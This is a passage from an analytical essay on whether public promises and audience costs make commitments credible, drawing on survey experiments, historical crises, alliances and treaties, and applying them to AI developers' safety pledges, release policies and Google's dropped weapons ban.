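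Real threats are mostly addressed to governments, and officials might judge them differently from the public. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved they thought the sender was, and members of the public also responded to both signals. This makes it less likely that Quek's results apply only to people who take surveys for small payments.

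Still, it is easier to say one believes a threat than to act on that belief. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, people played a signalling game for real stakes. Senders whom Quek had assigned strong resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. The cost was large enough that, in equilibrium, only resolved senders should have paid it, so receivers who reasoned as the models assume would have given way more often to senders who paid. That game used sunk costs, and receivers may find a penalty for backing down easier to interpret.

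A tied-hands signal also requires the receiver to foresee the punishment. A developer's investors might revolt over a skipped audit, but this won't reassure a customer who doesn't expect them to. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people foresee such punishment. In October 2025, 1,404 Americans read about a foreign country in dispute with the United States over a military base. In some versions, the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in others the leader made no threat. Participants estimated whether the leader's own people would approve.

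Respondents expected an empty threat to lower the leader's approval by 28.6 percentage points. While the outcome was still open, the threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points if the country was a democracy and 23.7 points if it was a dictatorship. Both results fit the theory, but the second doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because a threat may alarm people even if nobody would punish the leader for abandoning it.

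The type of government made no significant difference to either result. Takei and colleagues conclude that dictators can tie their hands as effectively as elected leaders. That may go too far, since they asked about approval and a dictator can often survive without it. Company founders who control most of the votes may be in a similar position, because everyone can foresee that shareholders will be furious but unable to remove them.

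### Do audiences punish an empty threat?

The political scientist Michael Tomz published the standard experiment on punishment in 2007. Americans read that one country had invaded another. In some versions, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others, the president threatened to push the invader back and then did not. Tomz also varied the invader's government, motives and strength, and what was at stake for the United States, so that the result would not depend on the details of one crisis. As Levy and colleagues report, the empty threat moved opinion against the president by 16 percentage points. Of those who gave reasons for disapproving, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

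But the second president, unlike the first, both made a threat and failed to carry it out. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that audiences can punish either. They call disapproval of the threat itself a belligerence cost, and they designed an experiment to separate it from disapproval of inconsistency. Someone who dislikes threats will dislike the president for making one even if the president carries it out. A belligerence cost may therefore discourage leaders from making threats, but it gives them no reason to carry out a threat they have already made. This means some of Tomz's 16 points may do nothing to tie a president's hands.

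Voters may also think that a president who threatened an invader and then gave up was bad at the job. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) criticises the earlier vignettes for failing to separate incompetence, belligerence and inconsistency. Incompetence complicates a sender's decision about whether to keep its word less than belligerence does. If customers leave a developer because skipping a promised audit makes it look disorganised, they are still punishing the breach, even if they don't care about honesty. Few customers would resent a developer for promising an audit, so belligerence costs probably matter less for AI promises than for military threats, though some investors might object to the delay.

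Another limitation of Tomz's comparison is that it measures a president who backs down against one who never made a threat, but a president who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore compared approval after backing down with approval after successful and unsuccessful wars. They also found that presidents could change the size of the audience cost through rhetoric alone, which suggests that a sender has some control over how tightly it ties its hands.

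### Breaking a promise to hold back

Presidents in most of these experiments threatened to act, whereas an AI developer that says it will withhold a model until an audit is promising restraint. Levy and colleagues extended Tomz's design to cover both threats to act and promises of restraint. In the summer of 2014, they asked 2,226 Americans about a president who either threatened to intervene against an invader or said that the United States would stay out. The president then either kept his word or did the opposite. In two further versions, the president changed course after receiving new information about American interests, and military experts agreed with the change.

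| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would intervene | Intervened | 53% | Not tested |
| Would intervene | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Would stay out | Intervened | 41% | 51% |

To isolate the effect of inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Among those who stayed out, approval was 22 points lower for the one who had threatened to intervene. Among those who intervened, it was 12 points lower for the one who had promised not to. People punished a broken promise of restraint, but about half as severely as an empty threat.

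In the same table, a president who has made a threat fares 24 points worse by backing down than by carrying it out. A president who has promised to stay out fares 10 points worse by breaking the promise than by keeping it. These differences also reflect how people feel about intervention itself, but a real president would take those feelings into account too.

Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why people judged the broken promise less harshly than the broken threat. When the president intervened after promising not to, people were more likely to assume he had learned something new, even if the scenario mentioned no new information. The promise was also vaguer than the threat. The president threatened to act "if the attack continued", which gave people a clear test, but he attached no conditions to staying out. Some people may have taken the promise to mean only that the United States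 would stay out for now. This is a problem for a developer that says it has "no plans" to release a model without an audit, because customers may not think it has broken its word when its plans change.

The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may also be unreliable. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, notes that a 2023 replication by Takei and Paolino did not find it, although a 2017 experiment by Quek found that people punished a leader for violating a commitment to peace. Patell and Guest share Yoder's doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. The experiment by Levy and colleagues doesn't settle that, since the president broke his promise in order to help a country that had been attacked. A government that broke its word in order to dominate a rival, or a company that did so to win a market, might anger outsiders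 more and its own supporters less.

### Good excuses

In this experiment, justifying a reversal with new information eliminated the approval penalty for breaking a promise to stay out, and made abandoning a threat more popular than carrying it out. A president who abandoned a threat after receiving new information had 65% approval, compared with 53% for one who carried out the threat. A president who broke a promise to stay out after receiving new information had 51% approval, the same as one who kept the promise.

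Levy and colleagues borrowed the idea from a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which had a similar but weaker result. Approval was 33% for a president who never got involved and 39% for one who made a threat and then backed down because of new information. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that such a president gained support, but it showed no sign of a penalty either. Levendusky and Horowitz also found that whether people punished an empty threat was closely related to how competent they thought the president was. An excuse may work so well because a leader who responds sensibly to new facts looks competent.

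*Is there a Trump effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that Republicans as well as Democrats punished Donald Trump for backing down from a threat, but that the penalty shrank if he said he was acting in the national interest.

The excuses in the experiments by Levy and colleagues and by Levendusky and Horowitz were unusually good, because the scenario presented the new information as fact and military experts agreed with the president. When Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' support separately, each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more. But participants had no reason to suspect that the president had invented either one. If a developer cancelled an audit and said that a competitor's launch had "changed the risk landscape", the developer might be the only source for that claim. Customers could reasonably be more sceptical of it than participants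 were of the president.

An audience isn't necessarily wrong to accept good excuses, since some promises do become bad ideas, like the audit that delays a security fix. But a developer tempted by money will offer the same excuse. Developers could reduce this problem by stating in the promise what would count as a good reason to break it and who would decide, so that they couldn't choose their excuse afterwards.

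### Reputation after a broken assurance

Takei's work on reputation comes closest to AI promises because it concerns assurances, or promises not to threaten others, and the people judging the breach are outsiders. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future. Both groups read about the same buildup, so the difference between their ratings reflects the broken commitment rather than the buildup itself.

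Learning of the earlier commitment reduced China's rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Americans were harder on a rival than on an ally that had done the same thing. If customers and officials are similarly forgiving of developers from their own country, the penalty for a broken AI promise will depend partly on who is judging the developer.

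Breaking the commitment did less consistent damage on other measures. Takei also asked respondents whether they supported the policy change, wanted to work with the country's government, and trusted its government and citizens. Three of the eight results showed a significant penalty. Respondents trusted both governments less and gave less support to Japan's policy change. None of the results showed a larger penalty for China than for Japan. Many respondents were evidently willing to keep dealing with a country whose promises they believed less. Customers who still like an AI developer's model might likewise keep using it after they stop trusting the developer's safety promises.

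The design also shows how much a reputation depends on someone keeping track of past promises. Takei expected few participants to know about either country's earlier commitment, and the penalty appeared when the scenario told them about it. Few customers are likely to know about a promise buried in a company's policy documents, either. Unless a journalist, competitor or watchdog points out the breach, most may react to the release as though the developer had never promised anything.

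Takei measured whether a broken assurance damages later ones, but left open whether the prospect of that damage makes an assurance more believable. An earlier experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) gives some support for the idea. Americans found China's assurances in a dispute with Japan less credible if they learned that China had violated commitments in a different dispute. But Takei points out that China's past behaviour was also more aggressive in that scenario, so people may have been reacting to the aggression as well as to the broken commitments.

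### From disapproval to a real penalty

Vignettes are good for showing that a reaction exists and what triggers it. Participants are randomly assigned a version to read, so a difference in approval between two large groups is unlikely to come from differences between the people in them. Researchers can therefore tell that people dislike inconsistency even when they do not object to the final policy, which would be very hard to establish from a single historical crisis.

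These experiments are much worse at measuring whether the penalty is large enough. A 12-point fall in approval might make a president lose an election, or it might have no effect if the next election is three years away. Survey participants also give up nothing when they disapprove, unlike a customer or employee who leaves a real developer. They usually answer a few minutes after learning of the breach, so a typical vignette can't show whether they would still care a year later. The scenario also makes the breach obvious, although noticing it may be the hardest part of punishing a real company.

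None of these vignettes involved a promise by an AI company. They are good evidence that people can object to the breaking of a promise in itself, and that a convincing excuse can remove the objection. They don't measure how many contracts or staff a developer would lose by skipping a promised audit.

### The temptation to cut safety in a race

A penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the temptation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this temptation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by having people compete for money. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one rival. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending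 after each further round. The winner got a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied.

A participant who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The risk worked like an automatic penalty for unsafe conduct, except that it didn't apply to participants who lost the race.

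Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. Such exploratory analyses, chosen after the main results are known, are more likely to turn up patterns due to chance.

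The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. When a participant had just played Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, which suggests that some people are more inclined to choose Unsafe than others.

The evidence that falling behind drives people to cut safety is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slight and in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are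 associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race, not only the previous round.

The game's payoffs show why copying a rival can make sense. In a nine-round race (the average length) with a maximum risk of 60%, a participant whose rival always plays Safe can expect a payoff of 59 by always playing Safe and about 49 by always playing Unsafe, so the risk is enough to deter cheating. If the rival always plays Unsafe, the participant can expect only about 5 by always playing Safe, but about 27 by always playing Unsafe. A penalty that keeps a developer honest when its competitors are careful can therefore fail as soon as one of them cuts corners.

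Raising the penalty helps, but it may not lead anyone to play Safe regardless of what their rival does. In a simulation that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results, the most successful strategy was to always play Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival at 60%, and to start with Safe and then copy the rival at 90%. This last strategy is much like promising to run an audit unless a competitor skips theirs. Participants could not make such promises to each other, and the researchers leave commitments, monitoring and liability to later experiments.

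## Evidence from crises, alliances and treaties

Survey respondents will punish a hypothetical president for breaking a promise, but that doesn't show whether real leaders fear such punishment or whether their rivals take it into account. In his original 1994 article on audience costs, Fearon called them crucial to how international crises unfold. Two later studies of the historical record found very little evidence of them.

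### Four crises after 1945

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched a database of crises since 1945 for democracies that had threatened authoritarian states. They picked cases that should favor the theory, either because the leader had issued a clear ultimatum or because people at home were arguing about the country's credibility. They found no clear case in which the public opposed using force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not going through with it. Such a case would have been the best evidence for the theory. They then studied four crises in detail, asking whether critics objected to the broken threat or to the policy itself, and whether the target of the threat had thought about the leader's position at home.

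The clearest ultimatum came in the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt had nationalised the canal, and Britain and France gave it twelve hours to pull its forces back and let theirs in. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but they stopped within days, after the United States threatened Britain's access to dollars. Days after the ceasefire, 53% of Britons agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis. Eden resigned two months later, mainly because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Many Britons were probably relieved when Eden halted the invasion, because in September 49% had opposed an ultimatum and only 34% had supported one. The opposition Labour Party had attacked Eden for threatening force, not for failing to follow through.

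Although Britain did use some force, which could be seen as Eden half keeping his word, Snyder and Borghard say that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had carried out the threat.

President Jimmy Carter lost support over Iran, where students had taken American diplomats hostage in November 1979. In April 1980, Carter said that military action was the only step left if sanctions failed. A rescue mission failed a week later, and Carter never carried out a military strike. By June, 74% of Americans rated his handling of the crisis negatively. But 58% had already wanted stronger action in January, three months before the threat. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter's actions didn't match his words, though they note that pollsters never asked about this.

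The border war between China and India in 1962 comes closest to fitting the theory. In 1959, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his government's correspondence with China about the disputed border. Indians were outraged, and Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up the territory. Snyder and Borghard argue that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor, and that Nehru had wanted a hard line all along. Slantchev, in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, counts the crisis as support for the theory. He says Nehru had kept the talks secret for years until the opposition forced him to publish, and that a dispute the two governments might have settled privately then became intractable. Both accounts could be partly right, since publication may have ruled out a compromise by showing Indians what China was doing, even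 if few of them cared whether Nehru kept his word.

In the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy did worry about leaving a threat unfulfilled. In September 1962 he had warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and when it did so he told his advisers he should have said "we don't care". His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the United States had promised only to act, so a blockade would be enough. Snyder and Borghard think Kennedy faced this problem only because a hawkish public had pushed him into the warning. They also found little sign that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles because of Kennedy's position at home. Khrushchev had sent them even though his foreign minister had told him they would cause a "political explosion" in the United States.

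### Leaders who leave themselves a way out

McNamara could find a loophole because Kennedy's warning was vague, as most threats are. President Eisenhower, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case of a leader using a threat to create a commitment he did not already have. A vague threat gives a leader time to find out how determined the other side is and is less likely to provoke a war that neither side wants. A leader who backs down can also say that the rival did something slightly different from what the threat covered, or that a smaller step fulfilled it. A developer that promises "appropriate external testing" is similarly free to decide later what counts as keeping the promise.

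The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in a 2012 article, *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*. He examined a dozen crises (listed in the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*), from a war scare between France and Germany in 1875 to the Cuban missile crisis. All of them involved great powers, at least one of which was a democracy, and ended without war. Trachtenberg argued that the theory works only if the rival understands that fear of punishment at home makes it hard for a democratic leader to back down. He found that democratic leaders seldom tried to tie their hands, that rivals paid little attention when they did, and that other factors, such as military preparations, better explained who backed down.

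Some of his cases are less one-sided than that summary suggests. In 1898, Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic documents, probably hoping to calm public opinion. Instead, they set off many angry speeches that ruled out even minor concessions. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Germany's foreign minister deliberately stirred up public feeling to strengthen his bargaining position, and his government suffered serious political damage when it settled for less. Slantchev points to both as evidence that publicity can constrain leaders, whether or not they mean it to. He also complains that Trachtenberg says very little about what rivals thought, even though Trachtenberg's argument depends on it.

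Trachtenberg returned to the question in a forum titled *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014). He argued that Kennedy, despite his strong public statements, did not feel bound to do whatever was needed to save South Vietnam. Bronwyn Lewis argued in the same forum that President Richard Nixon's promises to South Vietnam did not bind him either. Richard Betts, a commentator, was only half convinced that either president had been ready to accept defeat. Kennedy died before he had to choose, so the argument about him depends on guesses about his intentions.

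Snyder and Borghard's strongest finding is that audiences care more about the policy than about consistency. But an audience that cares only about results may still have reason to punish a leader who backs down. In the model in *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, citizens always punish leaders who start a crisis and then retreat, although they place no value on consistency for its own sake. Still, a promise makes a commitment more credible only if breaking it adds to the penalty. If customers would leave a developer for releasing an unaudited model whether or not it had promised an audit, the developer has a good reason to run audits, but the promise adds nothing to that reason.

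### If the penalty works, nobody sees it

Defenders of the theory reply that historians should find it hard to observe these penalties, because leaders who expect a ruinous penalty avoid threats they might not carry out. The penalties that leaders do suffer will therefore tend to be light ones they were willing to risk. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) reports that this problem led the political scientist Kenneth Schultz to compare audience costs to dark matter.

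Suppose ten developers consider promising an audit. Six expect to skip it and stay silent because customers would punish them for breaking a promise. The other four promise audits and run them. An outsider sees four promises, no breaches and no punishment. The outsider would see the same thing if nobody would have punished a breach and the four developers had announced audits they were going to run anyway, so the outsider can't tell from this record whether a penalty exists.

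Snyder and Borghard think the reply goes too far. Leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can then see what happens to them. Suez seems especially useful because Eden apparently meant to go through with the operation and stopped under American pressure. He had not chosen a threat he could safely abandon, so selection is a less convincing explanation for his mild treatment.

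Slantchev offers another defence, arguing that leaders would not take such trouble to avoid clear commitments unless they believed that breaking one would hurt them. That is reasonable, but leaders also have other reasons to be vague, such as not wanting to provoke the enemy. A company's lawyers might likewise remove a firm promise from a safety policy because they fear a lawsuit, or because nobody knows yet whether the company can keep it.

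The selection argument explains much less about the behaviour of rivals. If a threat succeeds because backing down would have been too damaging for the leader, the leader never suffers the penalty, but the rival should have considered that penalty before giving way. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, warn against expecting too much from archives, since a leader who plans to manipulate the public has good reason not to write the plan down. They add that historians can't easily observe how the other side interpreted a threat. Still, a threatened government has less reason to hide its reasoning, so it is a problem for the theory that so little evidence has turned up of rivals considering the penalty.

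Researchers can also try to estimate the hidden penalties. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* models countries that repeatedly decide whether to start, escalate or abandon disputes, taking future penalties into account. It estimates a separate audience cost for each country from how the countries behaved. According to the paper, countries with higher audience costs start more disputes because they expect their opponents to back down. But higher costs would also produce more peace overall, since they discourage other countries from starting disputes with them. The size of the cost depends partly on press freedom and the rules for removing leaders.

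This makes the theory more testable than the dark matter comparison suggests, because the model makes predictions about who starts disputes and who gives way. But the estimates assume that leaders play roughly the game in the model, so they are better evidence of how large the penalties would have to be than of whether the penalties exist. The selection reply explains why historians find few punished leaders, but it is not evidence that leaders would have been punished. If the theory counted every kept promise and every refusal to promise as support, it could never be shown to be wrong.

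### Alliances

Leaders can't be as vague in a defence treaty as in a speech, and they usually sign one long before a crisis. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser used such treaties to compare tied hands with sunk costs in *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014). A nuclear-armed state ties its hands when it signs a defence pact, because it stakes its reputation on helping its ally. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory is a sunk cost, because the state pays for them whether or not it ever helps. Quek estimates that one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year to maintain, although the weapons would hardly change the outcome of a nuclear war.

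Fuhrmann and Sechser found that, from 1950 to 2000, countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to become the target of a violent dispute. Stationing nuclear weapons in those countries had no clear additional benefit. This is some of the best historical evidence for tying hands, since the promise seems to have deterred attackers without the expense of stationing weapons abroad. But states don't choose allies or place weapons at random. They may ally with countries they would defend anyway, which would make the alliance look more effective than it is. They may also send weapons to the allies in most danger, which would make the weapons look less effective than they are.

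Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, cites a study by Brett Ashley Leeds that found that allies break their commitments in about 25% of cases once a war starts. That figure probably exaggerates how unreliable alliances are in general, because an aggressor is more likely to attack a country whose allies look unlikely to help.

Martin concludes that alliances and other international institutions are "weak commitment" devices, with penalties large enough to keep some members honest but not all. In her model, a state decides whether to join an institution, and a partner then decides whether to cooperate with it. Suppose cheating the partner is worth 10, and the institution imposes a penalty of 5 for cheating. Honest cooperation is worth 7 to a reliable state and 3 to an unreliable one. Cheating yields 5 after the penalty, so the reliable state will cooperate and the unreliable one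 will cheat. Both want to join, so the partner can't tell from membership which kind of state it is dealing with. If the partner gains 4 from honest cooperation and loses 6 when cheated, it should cooperate only if it thinks the state is more than 60% likely to be reliable.

Martin then adds an entry requirement that reduces each state's payoff from joining. If it reduces the payoff by 6, a reliable state still gains 1, but an unreliable one would lose 1 and stays out, so the partner can trust every member. If the reduction is only 4, unreliable states also gain by joining, and if it is 8, nobody joins. An entry requirement can therefore make up for a weak penalty, but only if the institution sets it at about the right level. An industry safety body could do this by requiring developers to build testing facilities before they join.

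A much larger penalty would also solve the problem in this example. Martin suggests that states avoid such penalties because they can't be sure how valuable cooperation will be in future. If cooperation becomes much less valuable for a while, a member facing a severe penalty may leave altogether, whereas a milder penalty lets it break a rule and stay.

### Do treaties constrain or screen?

States that sign a treaty usually comply with it, but they may have signed because they were going to comply anyway. The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed about whether this explains compliance with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions or discriminate between foreign currencies. A government may be tempted to break this promise in a financial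 crisis to stop money from leaving the country.

In 2000, Simmons compared governments that had accepted Article VIII with governments that had not, controlling for economic and political conditions. Those that had accepted it were less likely to restrict payments, and Simmons argued that they were protecting their reputations. Martin's summary puts more weight on another of Simmons's findings, that governments complied mainly when compliance was easy.

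Controls of this kind adjust only for differences that researchers can measure. Suppose that 80% of signatories and 30% of other countries avoid restrictions. Some of that 50-point gap might be because signatories are richer, and a researcher can adjust for wealth. But some might be because their finance ministers believe in open markets, which no dataset records. Such ministers would be more likely to accept Article VIII and to avoid restrictions even without it.

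In 2005, von Stein therefore modelled the decisions to sign and to comply together, allowing for unmeasured factors that affected both. Most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Martin quotes her as saying that the commitment has "little constraining power independent of the factors that lead states to sign". In the terms used for the audit promise, Article VIII had a screening effect but little or no binding effect.

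Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. They pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain its signatories, so evidence of screening doesn't show that signatories are unconstrained. They also objected that von Stein's method depended on strong statistical assumptions about unobserved factors. When they instead matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they still found a substantial effect. But matching can only make countries similar in ways that researchers have measured, which was von Stein's original complaint, so neither method can fully settle the question.

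Even if von Stein is right, penalties may have mattered. Martin attributes the screening to the burdens of joining, but notes that von Stein says little about what those burdens were. Governments may have stayed out because they expected to break the rules and feared the penalty, in which case the prospect of a penalty affected which governments joined.

Other agreements seem to do more than screen. Martin cites a study by Yoram Haftel of treaties in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Foreign investment increased only after both countries had ratified the treaty, not when they signed it. Investors apparently wanted a promise that was legally in force, though governments that ratify may also be the more serious ones.

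### When an AI company keeps its promise

The same problem arises when a developer promises an audit and then has it done. The developer may have wanted the audit all along, or it may have wanted to skip it but decided that breaking its promise would be worse. Researchers will find it harder to tell which is true than Simmons and von Stein did, because they can compare only a few leading developers instead of more than a hundred countries. Most of those developers have also made similar promises, which leaves few comparable developers that made none.

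Timing can help show whether the promise changed the developer's behavior. If the developer was already commissioning audits before it promised them, its later audits are weak evidence that the promise had any effect. If it started only afterwards, the promise might be responsible, but so might a new safety team that wanted both the promise and the audits. Stronger evidence would be the developer keeping its promise when a competitor is about to launch and the delay has become expensive. The most direct evidence would come from inside the company, such as minutes of a meeting where managers argued for releasing the model early and lost because the company had publicly promised not to.

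## What AI principles, release policies and audit pledges put at stake

An AI company's promise can tie its hands only if outsiders can tell from the wording when the company has broken it. In *Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner made an early attempt to sort such promises by the kind of cost behind them. They looked for AI examples of each of Quek's four mechanisms.

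"Decoding Intentions" lists governments' own statements of AI policy, votes in multilateral bodies, and public commitments to test and evaluate models as examples of tying hands. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs cover continuing work, such as verifying AI systems or keeping account of the chips in data centres. The paper counts investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost, since the developer may later recover the money.

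CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something "if they back down or fail to make good". Strictly, that describes only tied hands, since a testing facility costs the same whether or not its owner keeps promises. The list of examples shows where a penalty might come from but doesn't show that one exists. For example, a government that votes for a resolution on AI and then ignores it loses nothing if everyone has forgotten the vote.

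The report has three case studies: military AI, the release of large language models, and what it calls democratic AI, meaning governments' promises to build human rights and privacy into the technology. In the democratic AI case, CSET warns that the United States could be accused of hypocrisy. Such accusations are an audience cost, whether or not the government meant to create one. CSET also warns of a rift with partners who don't share the principles, which could happen even if the United States kept its word.

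### Claude's delay and GPT-4's system card

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it until March 2023. NDTV reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said an early release could have set off a race, and that Anthropic lost its lead in the market by waiting. CSET classed the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited and could not recover it.

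The delay did not tie Anthropic's hands, because the company had made no public promise to wait and could have launched Claude at any time without breaking its word. If it had announced in mid-2022 that it would not be the first to release a chatbot of this kind, an early launch would have broken that promise and damaged its reputation. The delay showed how much Anthropic was willing to give up at the time, but it put nothing at stake for later decisions. Most outsiders also learned of the delay only after it was over, and they had to take Anthropic's word that the reason was caution and not that the product needed more work.

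OpenAI's signal was the system card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card describes a model's risks and the tests its developer has run. CSET found that researchers valued the card but that it did less to persuade a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier without comparable safety documentation, and competitors had rushed to catch up. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to speed products through its reviews. The card mostly described work OpenAI had already done, so it tied the company's hands only by leading people to expect another card with the next model.

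Toner was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI when the report came out. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said that the comparison with Anthropic enraged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that he then lied to other directors to try to get her removed. The board was already discussing whether to dismiss him, and did so in November 2023. Staff threatened to leave in large numbers, and Altman returned with a mostly new board.

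If Toner's account is right, an unfavourable comparison by a think tank was enough to worry the head of a leading developer. But the heaviest penalty, a threat by staff to leave en masse, fell on the directors who had tried to discipline him. Staff can therefore impose severe penalties without helping to enforce safety promises, especially if a slower launch would reduce the value of their shares.

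### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed uses the company would not pursue. The list included weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Thousands of employees had just protested against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some had resigned.

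The weapons promise was fairly clear for obvious cases, since building a missile guidance system would plainly have broken it. It was much less clear for general-purpose products. An army can use the same cloud service or language model for payroll and for choosing targets, and neither use is the product's principal purpose. Pichai also said openly that Google would keep working with the military in other areas. The surveillance promise was vaguer still, because no institution keeps an agreed list of the norms it referred to.

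Google's employees were best placed to notice a breach, and they had shown they were willing to punish one. The pledge seems to have affected at least one decision. In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might have lost the contract anyway.

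Pichai had reserved the right to adapt the principles as Google learned more. On 4 February 2025, Google published a new version without the list of prohibited uses. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, pointed to global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, but it does not name any kind of product that it will refuse to build.

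Google faced no clear penalty for the change. Its parent company, Alphabet, published quarterly results the same day, and Alphabet's shares fell by about 7% the next day. But investors had more obvious reasons to sell, including disappointing cloud revenue and a plan to invest $75 billion that year. Some employees objected, but their position was weaker than in 2018. The year before the change, Google had dismissed about 50 people over sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

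Meta and OpenAI had also dropped their early bans on military use, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), so customers who objected to Google's change could not easily punish it by moving to a large competitor with a stricter policy. The incentive to drop such bans had also grown. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon made awards to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Google has since signed a deal for classified work despite opposition from employees, as reported in The Information's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal With Pentagon Amid Employee Opposition*.

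None of this breaks the 2018 promise, because Google withdrew the promise first. The pledge may have kept Google out of some military work for nearly seven years, but the penalty for deleting it was small, which limited how much it could bind the company. A rival government could also take a change in one company's ethics page as information about what the United States intends. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

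### Release thresholds and ways around them

Release policies are more detailed than principles. A developer names dangerous abilities a model might acquire, tests for them, and promises certain safeguards before releasing a model that has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy the company set for itself, covers risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks and defines two thresholds, High and Critical. Broadly, a model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. Those laws add legal penalties, which a purely voluntary policy lacks.

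The newer framework sorts each risk into tiers, some of which it describes specifically. A model is in the top tier for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, and an outside expert could design a test for that. But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the tier by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", in which test results are only one part. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and OpenAI warns that they may change substantially.

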